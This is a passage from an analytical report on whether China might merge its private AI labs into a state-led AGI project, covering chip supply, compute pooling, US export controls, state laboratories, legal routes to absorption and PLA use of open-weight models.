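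Huawei is also central to a secret project in Shenzhen to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which is needed to make the most advanced chips and is sold only by the Dutch company ASML. A Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah in December 2025 reported that Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, under a chip strategy that Ding runs. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers worked on the machine under false names. A prototype was producing EUV light in 2025 but had not yet made working chips. Asia Times (2025) reported that the government's target for working chips is 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

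The older type of machine, known as DUV, is further along. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (Park, 2026). ASML makes around 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*), though Chinese toolmakers do much better in other steps, such as etching. The Shanghai company is less than three years old, and people in the industry think China formed it by gathering staff and research from firms under American sanctions, which would make it a real case of consolidation.

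The finished chips are still well behind. Huawei's late-2025 phone processor, the most advanced made in China at the time, performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship phone, according to analysts cited by Lee (2026) in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's earlier 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that China stockpiled before export controls took effect, and warns against trusting announcements of breakthroughs. China has made progress since then, but more slowly than it did on the bomb, and after 12 years of state funding it is still catching up with technology that others already sell.

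Beijing has responded with more coordination. Its five-year plan for the electronics industry, published in September 2026, puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first. Analysts quoted in *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (People's Daily Online, 2026) see this as a move away from piecemeal fixes. The state has enlisted Huawei in this effort without absorbing the company.

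Huawei's example is encouraging for the AI labs, but the company was unusually easy to enlist. Sanctions meant it needed Chinese chips to survive, so it shared the government's goal. Many of its partners were state-backed from the start, so Beijing did not have to take them from private owners. A lab with paying customers and its own idea of how to reach AGI might resist a national plan much harder.

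### How AGI differs from a bomb

In March 2023, Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed as a member of China's top political advisory body that the country give general AI the same status as the Two Bombs, One Satellite programme. Others apply the precedent more broadly. Chen concludes from it that China should press on with the new-type system, especially for large scientific projects. Jiang Xiaosheng (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, sees lessons for advanced weapons and other fields. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *How China learned to love the bomb*, the Party has encouraged such comparisons since 1999, when it created a medal for the programme's scientists after decades of saying little about them.

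China's AI policy has so far followed a different model. Yu sums it up with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Charles Sun of Yale, in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, finds that the state makes the choices it prefers cheaper, for example by subsidising electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips, rather than telling firms which models to build. Sui's and Liang's accounts of the new-type system also imply that copying the 1960s approach would be a mistake, though neither was writing about AGI.

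The biggest difference is that nobody has shown how to build AGI. Soviet experts explained to Chinese scientists in 1958 how a fission bomb worked. The hydrogen bomb's design was secret, but China at least knew that the Americans and Soviets had made one. A single AGI project would have to pick a route with less evidence that it would work. Zhu, for example, has long doubted that large language models will lead to AGI, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have bet on them. If the state put either side in charge of everyone's chips and the other was right, the whole country would lose time. This argument for keeping several labs would weaken considerably if an American company built AGI first, because Chinese researchers would then know that it was possible and probably know roughly how to do it.

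The bomb also had only one customer, the armed forces, which did not need it to be cheap, and the nuclear ministry did not depend on sales. AI labs have millions of users, who help pay for research and expose a model's faults within hours of its release. When China put the bomb first, it let civilian nuclear work decline, which did little immediate harm. Letting civilian AI work decline would undermine the government's own plan to spread AI through the economy.

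In the 1960s the people with the necessary skills already worked for the state and had no other employer to go to. Many of today's best AI researchers work for private companies. The EUV project shows that a secret state effort can still recruit scarce specialists, but some of them came from a foreign company, so China lost nothing when they left it. An AGI project would have to take most of its people from Chinese labs already working on the same problem.

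Success was also much easier to recognise than it would be with AGI. The nuclear ministry defined a hydrogen bomb as one that yielded more than a million tons of TNT, at least 30% of it from fusion, and the 1967 test reached 3.3 million. AGI has no agreed test, so officials running the only project in the country could choose a benchmark, train a model to do well on it and report success to Xi. This is harder when several labs compete, because customers can compare their models. American models would also be a check, if their makers released them.

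The precedents therefore favour a national project that gives several teams the same goal and merges them only when one approach has clearly won. A Party commission could set the goal, and a company like Huawei could coordinate the work. The state would need the power to assign engineers and chips, which is far more than it has publicly asked of the labs so far, but it would not need to take ownership of the labs. In 1961 the nuclear ministry needed only priority for its orders to get what it wanted from most factories.

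## Whether a shortage of chips would force the labs to pool computing power

The strongest economic argument for consolidation is that China has far fewer advanced AI chips than the United States and divides them among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project can use. If so, a country with fewer chips could keep up by concentrating them. In the group's AI 2027 scenario, China has 15% of the world's advanced compute and starts in 2026 to gather two-thirds of it into one national effort. By December 2026 there was no public sign that China was actually doing this.

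### The size of the gap

According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek believes it has achieved results comparable to those of leading American labs with about a twentieth (5%) of their computing power. This figure, from minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, compares companies and does not measure China's total compute as a share of America's. The minutes, which neither DeepSeek nor its founder, Liang, has confirmed, put the company's stock at the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as big as the largest American ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

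The gap between the two countries is smaller. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects that the American total will be six or seven times larger in 2027, or 12 times larger if Washington strictly enforces its controls.

The gap in production is much wider. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, an American lead of at least 43 to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, though Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter controls. China has more compute than its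 own factories could supply because its companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips.

A Chinese estimate is much more favorable to China. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in September that China had 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures probably include ordinary servers, which are of little use for training large models.

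Chinese companies are also spending less than American ones. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four biggest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. The state could make up some of the difference, but more money would not immediately buy more chips. The DeepSeek minutes describe production capacity as the main constraint on Huawei's newest systems.

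### What pooling would gain

Suppose China has 5 units of compute, split evenly among five labs, and the United States has 100, split evenly among four. Each American lab then has 25 times as much compute as each Chinese lab. If the Chinese labs pooled their chips in one project, each American lab would have only five times as much compute as that project, although the United States as a whole would still have 20 times as much as China.

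More generally, let G be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, n the number of Chinese labs and m the number of American ones, with equal shares within each country. An American lab has G × n/m times as much compute as a Chinese lab. Pooling all the Chinese compute reduces this to G/m. With five Chinese labs and four American ones, the results are:

| National gap (G) | Gap between single labs | Gap after China pools |
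|---|---|---|
| 6, Rhodium's lower figure for 2027 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 12, under strict American enforcement | 15 | 3 |
| 20, the example above | 25 | 5 |

Pooling looks most effective when the shortage is moderate. At a six-fold gap, a pooled Chinese project would have nearly as much compute as a single American lab. At a 20-fold gap, it would still be far behind, and China would have given up four lines of research and the benefits of competition.

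Pooling does not create any compute. If the five labs took turns using all the chips, each for a fifth of the year, each would do as much computing as before but finish its big runs sooner. One lab would get five times as much compute only if the other four labs' research were cancelled and their chips given to it. That increase would happen only once. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year, so a five-fold increase would equal about one year of that growth.

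The example also assumes that the chips are interchangeable, that the project can use all of them together and that the American labs do not pool theirs. Its assumption of equal shares is particularly unrealistic. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, into China by the end of 2025. That was about a third of the country's AI compute, which implies a total of around two million H100 equivalents. DeepSeek's 20,000 would be roughly 1% of this. Pooling the start-ups' chips would therefore achieve little. A national project would need chips from the big internet groups and cloud providers, which use them to run profitable businesses.

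The pressure to pool chips could still grow as training runs get bigger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough compute for a frontier training run, not as much as the United States. When the largest American cluster had about 100,000 chips, a stock of two million could in principle have supplied 20 clusters of that size. The same stock would supply only four to six clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, the next size CSIS discusses. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Unless China's stock grows as fast as the training runs, it will support fewer frontier labs.

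### If most of the chips serve users

Labs also need chips to serve their users. If every lab in the example used 80% of its compute for this, an American lab would have 5 units left for training and a Chinese lab would have 0.2. Pooling the Chinese training chips would still cut the gap from 25-fold to five-fold. If the Chinese labs had to use 90% because they had so few chips, the gap would be 50-fold before pooling and 10-fold after.

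But the state could then also take chips away from users. Cutting the share that serves them from 80% to 60% would double the compute for training without merging any labs. Shutting down the chatbots would give a pooled project 5 units, as many as an American lab uses for training. Taking chips from users would reduce revenue, anger them and set back the AI+ plan.

A shortage may therefore hurt users before it stops a big training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly says that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than individual training runs. Chinese companies can also use foreign data centres to serve customers, which leaves more chips in China for training. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread.

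The distinction between training models and running them would matter less if AI systems took over most AI research, because the chips used to run models would then also be used for research. A government that expected this soon would have a stronger reason to gather as many chips as it could.

### American rules in 2026

The United States loosened its policy on chips before tightening it. In January a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made it possible to sell some advanced chips to China, up to half the volume of each product sold in the United States. According to ChinaTechNews, regulators approved nearly 900,000 chips for buyers including Alibaba and Tencent. Larger sales would greatly ease the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least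 2028.

Washington then restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. On 31 May the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, clarified that sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a licence (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

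The effects came quickly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December.

American companies and officials are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The White House has published a memo on the practice, and a House committee unanimously passed a bill to address it. Officials have warned that some forms could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Because the law is unsettled, Anthropic wants Congress to declare such distillation illegal.

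Distillation saves compute because a lab can copy good answers instead of running the experiments needed to teach its model to produce them. Without it, each Chinese lab would have to run more of those experiments itself, and the labs would duplicate much of the work. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the labs as facing pressure on both distillation and chip supply. The labs could respond by sharing training data, which would be a much smaller step than sharing chips.

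### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make pooling less urgent. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute, according to ChinaTechNews. Together with Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, this suggests that more than half of that compute comes through channels Washington wants to close.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find signs of smuggling in trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the gap has legitimate causes, since China counts goods by where they were made and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 each on average, a typical price for AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones.

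According to ChinaTechNews, the November rule controls the supply of chips to data centres but not the renting of computing power. A bill to cover rentals passed the House in January by 369 votes to 22 but has not passed the Senate. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Beijing has responded to the shortage by looking for more chips. China's main intelligence service has made getting around American technology controls a national priority, according to reporting cited by ChinaTechNews. This helps the labs without requiring any of them to give up chips.

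A state project would also have trouble using chips abroad, which would stay under foreign law. An operator willing to rent to ByteDance might refuse a project openly run by the Chinese government. China could therefore lose some of the compute it meant to concentrate by absorbing a lab. If Washington barred all Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, Beijing would no longer have this reason to avoid a takeover.

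### Pooling without a merger

The current five-year plan includes a national computing network to connect data centres across the country. Such a network could let labs rent spare capacity from state computing centres while keeping their staff and research separate. It would work well for serving users and running small experiments. Large training runs are harder because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Long distances between chips and mixing Huawei chips with Nvidia ones both slow that exchange.

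The state already influences who gets new chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal (carried by Magzter) reported that officials were intervening in the distribution of SMIC's output to give Huawei priority. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* says the effects were clearest in public clouds and state-funded data centres. Beijing can also favour a lab by letting it buy foreign chips. In September 2026 it signalled that it might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip, according to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

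DeepSeek may be benefiting from this. Liang reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Tech Buzz China, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*), though "allocated" could simply mean that Huawei was rationing its customers. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*).

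There is no public record of Beijing making a lab hand over its chips or join a rival's training run. The labs still compete for supplies, and Reuters reported a scramble for Huawei chips after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Most of what they share is software. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run models on Huawei chips, so that other teams could use the chips more easily (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

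Directing new chips to one lab would be much easier than taking old ones from the others. Suppose again that five labs have one unit each, and that China's supply doubles within a year. If Beijing sent all the new chips to one lab, that lab would have 6 of the 10 units. The other four would complain, but they would keep their existing chips and could go on serving customers and testing their own ideas. Beijing could do this through import permits and Huawei's order book, without buying a share in any lab. So if a shortage were severe enough to make China concentrate its compute, Beijing would probably favour one lab before it merged several.

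## State-run laboratories and the ways a private lab could be merged into one

The party-state already runs its own AI laboratories, but none of them trains China's best general-purpose models. A national project led by one of them would need the private labs' researchers and methods. Chinese law gives Beijing several ways to get these, from an ordinary share purchase to a wartime requisition.

### The state's own laboratories

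City and provincial governments set up four of the main candidates to absorb a private lab between 2018 and 2020, with help from national ministries. The other candidates are an old institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the research arms of the state telecom companies.

| Body | Main backers | Research direction | Known compute | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Beijing city and the science ministry, 2018 | Models for images, video and robots; shared software | No reliable figure | Emu3.5 (2025) |
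| Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) | Beijing city and two ministries, 2020 | Agents that learn from little data, as children do | No reliable figure | Tong Tong, a virtual child |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city, 2020 | Models for science; testing of other labs' models | Over 30,000 chips, unconfirmed | Intern-S2-Preview-397B (August 2026) |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong and Shenzhen, 2018 | Computing networks; models on Huawei chips | 4,096 Huawei chips in its 2020 machine | Pengcheng Mind (2023) |
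| Institute of Automation | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 1956 | Models that combine text, images and sound | Shares a 400-petaflop centre in Wuhan | Zidong Taichu series |
| State telecom companies | Central government | Models for business and government on Chinese chips | 8,192 Huawei chips for China Telecom's largest model | TeleChat3 (December 2025) |

Reliable figures on the state-run labs' funding and staff are scarce. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an unofficial profile of Shanghai AI Laboratory, estimates the lab's budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan a year. Even the lower figure would be nearly seven times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, so this lab at least may not be short of money.

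BAAI was once ahead of the private sector. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, is also a founder of Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before he started Moonshot. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German think tank MERICS, traces Z.ai to Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, which also built the early ChatGLM models. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, earned his doctorate at the Institute of Automation. State institutions helped train the founders of at least three of the seven leading private labs, but those founders chose to build their best models outside those institutions.

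High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, describes the labs that local governments formed as important for basic research, technical standards and developing talent. Johnson reports that BIGAI, led by the language-model sceptic Zhu Songchun, shares with Peking and Tsinghua universities the task of building "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a person. BIGAI is not trying to compete with DeepSeek on chatbots.

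### The Wuhan programme

The most ambitious test of a different route to AGI is in Wuhan. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the city's East Lake high-tech zone announced a general AI platform that would bring AI into local factories, businesses and laboratories. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the two institutes that now do most of the research. The Institute of Automation leads Wuhan AI Research, which opened in December 2021 with a planned staff of 200 and helps develop Zidong Taichu. Peking University set up the second institute in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist.

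Zhu's institute, BIGAI, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual city whose residents have their own values and needs. Its designers feed in data on individuals, groups and public services, try out a policy and watch how the virtual residents react. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and suggested using it to monitor population flows and give officials early warning of trouble. A BIGAI researcher said in March 2025 that it could simulate millions of people. The project is linked to AGI by a theory, known as embodiment, that an AI must learn by acting in an environment. On this theory, each use of AI in the city also gives it experience that helps it improve.

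Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the programme to other cities if it shows promise, and they think it could matter far more than DeepSeek's early models. That is hard to accept because the evidence so far is largely announcements by the developers and the city. A simulator that predicts crowds would be useful to the police even if it never led to AGI.

The programme also had little computing power for a frontier project. The Wuhan AI Computing Centre reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, it equals the capacity of about 400 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2% of DeepSeek's reported stock. The centre was serving some 300 companies. Planners expected the whole city to have 75 times as much compute in 2025, but this would be spread over many centres with different owners and users.

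A leader who believed in the Wuhan approach would have less use for DeepSeek's staff than for robots and city data, which the state can already get. The central government does not seem to have committed to that approach. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* finds that the government supports several approaches to AI at once without settling on one.

### How the results compare

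Shanghai AI Laboratory offers the best comparison with the private labs. In February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model. The lab calls it the largest open science model in the world, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). In August it released Intern-S2-Preview-397B. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model with four private Chinese models and three American ones. The table shows some of the scores, most of which are percentages.

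| Test | Intern-S2 | Best private Chinese model | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 84.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| WildClawBench (long agent tasks) | 44.7 | 54.2 (GLM-5.2) | 64.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.6 | 62.1 (GLM-5.2) | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 92.5 (GLM-5.2) | 97.1 (GPT-5.5) |
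| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 87.8 (Qwen3.5) | 91.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciReasoner (scientific reasoning) | 64.0 | 51.7 (Kimi K2.7 Code) | 61.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Biology-Instructions (DNA, RNA and proteins) | 56.9 | 9.1 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 13.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The state lab's model, Intern-S2, is far ahead in some specialised areas of science, which its developers trained it for. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat it on all eight tests of agent work, though by less than a point on two. Intern-S2 beat DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a model from April, on all eight. The gap between state and private labs is therefore smaller than the state labs' low profile suggests. But the comparison leaves out Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a month earlier, and the state lab chose the tests and ran many of them itself.

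The state lab also started from a private company's work. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, a release page by the lab's model team, states that the smaller, 35-billion-parameter version continues the training of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The larger version has the same number of parameters as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, so it was probably built on that model. If so, the lab's additional training raised the Terminal-Bench score from 51.3 to 67.4, which is an impressive gain. But that gain doesn't show whether the lab could match Alibaba at the earlier, more expensive stage of training.

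A lack of compute explains some of the gap, most clearly in Wuhan. It may not explain much in Shanghai. If LabIndex's estimate is right, the lab there has more chips than DeepSeek, although they may be weaker. Different goals probably matter more. A private lab's survival depends on people using its general model, and those users quickly find its faults. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* had only 404 downloads in a month, though the count was taken soon after release and few people have the hardware to run a model that large. The state also funds many institutes with different theories of intelligence. MERICS warns that China's computing projects need coordination to avoid fragmentation and waste.

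The telecom companies may catch up on compute first. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei trained a 1.1-trillion-parameter model on 8,192 Huawei processors. Huawei's new Atlas 950 system links the same number of newer chips so that they work more like one machine. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo expects its first users to include the telecoms, state-backed clouds and laboratories that need all-Chinese equipment. Private labs that can still get Nvidia chips have less reason to switch. But DeepSeek reportedly plans a Huawei data centre with about 20 times as many chips as China Telecom used.

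### Buying a lab outright

A state company can buy a private lab under ordinary company law. It would have the lab valued, get SASAC's approval for a purchase this large, and agree on a price with the owners. At DeepSeek, it would mainly have to persuade Liang. At Z.ai or MiniMax, Hong Kong's takeover code would require a buyer that reached 30% of the votes to offer to buy all the other shareholders' shares.

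Merger review could add up to 180 days, or more if the regulator paused the review. But companies normally have to file only if at least two of them each have annual sales in China above 800 million yuan. Z.ai's worldwide revenue in 2025 was about 750 million yuan, so a purchase assessed on that year's accounts would have fallen below the threshold.

Beijing has no law for taking over an AI company whose founder refuses to sell, though it has one for insurers. In February 2018 the insurance regulator took control of Anbang, a large private group whose chairman was facing prosecution for fraud. Officials ran the company for two years, a state-managed industry fund put in 60.8 billion yuan, and a new state-controlled insurer took over much of the business. The regulator relied on an article of the Insurance Law that allows a takeover when misconduct seriously threatens an insurer's ability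 to pay its debts.

A future AI law that let a regulator take over a lab for endangering national security would be a far clearer warning of absorption than the state taking another stake. If officials instead pressed a founder into selling, the public record would show only a voluntary deal.

### Moving the work into a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory needs only a contract and, usually, a new company or non-profit institute. The state would supply the building and chips, and one or more private labs would send researchers. The laboratory might do only basic research at first, but if it received all the new chips, the important training runs would move there and the best researchers would follow. The private company would keep its name, shareholders and chatbot, but it would depend on a laboratory it did not control.

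China has used parts of this model before. Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab together in 2017, and American Affairs describes the three-way structure as one that other places can copy. In 2021 Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory jointly released a language model with 260 billion parameters, trained partly on the state lab's Huawei machine. Neither company was absorbed through its partnership. Alibaba later developed Qwen itself, and Baidu kept its own AI business. A joint laboratory is therefore weak evidence of a takeover unless it also gets the computing power its partners need.

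This route is harder to hide than it looks, because researchers like to publish. China Telecom's report on TeleChat3 has 54 authors, 17 of whom work for Huawei. If DeepSeek's leading researchers began to list a state laboratory as their affiliation, outsiders would notice within months.

### Borrowing the researchers

In a secondment, employees work temporarily for another organisation while staying on their employer's payroll. A Party commission could give a lab a list of researchers to second, and the lab and a state institute could sign an agreement within weeks. The Labour Contract Law normally requires the employer and employee to agree in writing to change a contract, so a researcher could refuse. Refusing would be harder for a Party member or someone who needs official permission to travel.

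If the state borrowed a private lab's researchers, it would gain their knowledge but not automatically the lab's weights, data or chips. Borrowing 20 specialists to fix a failing training run would do the lab little harm, but borrowing the chief scientist and the heads of the main research teams for two years could leave it unable to build a competitive model. Outsiders might first notice that well-known people had stopped publishing or appearing at conferences, although that also happens for ordinary reasons.

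### Requisition in an emergency

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 would let Beijing take over a lab's equipment without the lab's consent. Normally the Standing Committee of the national legislature decides on mobilisation, and the president issues the order. If the country faces a direct threat that needs an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission may act before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. Military units and other bodies then tell local governments what they need, and the local governments requisition it.

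The law covers facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which would clearly include chips and data centres. It does not mention model weights. The broader National Defence Law, revised in 2020, also allows the state to take "other property" and lists threats to China's "development interests" among the grounds for mobilisation. Officials could argue that an American lead in AGI was such a threat. That would stretch the law's purpose, but a lab would have little chance of stopping them in court.

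Conscripting a lab's staff would be harder. During mobilisation the state can call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for "defence service", which the law describes as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and helping to keep public order. Officials would have to interpret "supporting military operations" broadly to make a civilian researcher design a new model, and compulsion would not guarantee good ideas.

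The state must also return requisitioned property to its owner after use and pay for any damage or loss. Requisition would therefore suit a short war much better than a research project with no end date. A mobilisation order would frighten investors and alert Washington, so Beijing is unlikely to use one just to speed up AI research.

The four routes would differ greatly in speed. The times below are rough estimates that assume officials in Beijing agree with one another.

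| Route | Likely time | What outsiders could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Three to six months if unlisted, up to a year if listed | Company register, stock-exchange notices | Formal absorption |
| Joint laboratory | Months to open, one or two years to become the real centre | Authors' affiliations, job adverts, chip deliveries | Consolidation, if several labs join |
| Secondment | Weeks | Missing or changed names on papers | Directed work; consolidation if several labs' core teams go |
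| Requisition | Days for equipment, months to make good use of it | Mobilisation order, interrupted services | Formal absorption, at least temporarily |

### Who would lead

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical case among the state bodies. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used system for testing them. Triolo notes that it is also a government-supported institute, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors' models. He finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to those models before release. It would need new powers to direct DeepSeek or Alibaba, and their researchers might reasonably question why a lab that builds on Alibaba's Qwen models should be in charge.

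China Mobile would be better at owning a lab than at leading its research. It has money, data centres and a small stake in DeepSeek, but it has no model good enough to make the best researchers willing to follow its plans. Peng Cheng Laboratory could connect the computing centres. BIGAI could lead a programme built around robots, but it would be a strange choice to run one based on language models, given its director's doubts about them.

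The private labs would therefore probably lead the research in any merged project, whatever it was called. Beijing could appoint a Party official as chairman, have a telecom company supply the chips and make someone like Liang chief scientist. State labs already recruit from business. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, used to run AI research at the online retailer JD.com. That forecast of private-lab leadership would change if a state lab trained a leading general model from scratch, or if the Wuhan approach began to outperform language models.

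A joint laboratory is the most likely of the four routes. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a system that has become more centralised, more concerned with security and more reliant on finance. A joint laboratory would suit this system because Beijing could direct the research by paying for the chips, and could stop paying if the project failed, whereas if it had bought the company it would still own it.

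## Military access to private labs' models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, might want Beijing to absorb a lab if the PLA needed models that a private company would not or could not supply. For now, the PLA can download most of China's best models for free and run them on its own computers. Public records show PLA units requesting systems built on DeepSeek, Qwen and other private models, usually from contractors rather than the labs.

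### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian bodies and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence agenda. The policy is meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to make the arms industry more competitive by letting private companies and universities bid for defence contracts.

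In January 2017 the Party set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, with Xi as chair. A defence-industry agency under MIIT licensed companies to work on weapons, and the military's equipment department advertised contracts online so that newcomers could find them. Provinces added their own fusion offices and investment funds.

Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" much less. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and think the goals have stayed the same. American sanctions are a likely reason. In May 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported the policy, which made the label a liability for anyone with foreign partners. Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress used the phrase "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities" instead.

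### What the law requires of companies

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep it secret. Military intelligence units, among other bodies, can request this help. The National Security Law of 2015 requires organisations to give "necessary" support to military bodies, the police and state security. The mobilisation law allows requisition in an emergency. It also requires companies that the government has assigned to wartime military production to keep the necessary technology and specialised staff ready in peacetime. No frontier lab is publicly known to have such an assignment.

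None of these laws mentions model weights or specifies how much help a company must give. A signals-intelligence unit could easily argue that it needed a copy of an unreleased model, but it would have more trouble arguing that a lab must spend a year training a model to control drones. A lab is unlikely to test either argument in court. The laws show only that a company would find it hard to refuse to help the PLA, though Western officials often cite them as proof that Chinese companies do help.

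### Downloading open weights

A PLA engineer can download an open-weight model over an ordinary connection, carry it on a disk to an isolated network and train it further on classified documents without the lab knowing. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that a closed model, even a Chinese one, would leave the user dependent on a company that could cut off the service.

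Two sets of procurement records show which models the PLA wants. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of PLA documents from the past three years. Two US House committees published further examples in November 2026, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named | Source |
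|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI for a military office network | Z.ai's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A range for practising cyberattacks, in Anhui | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
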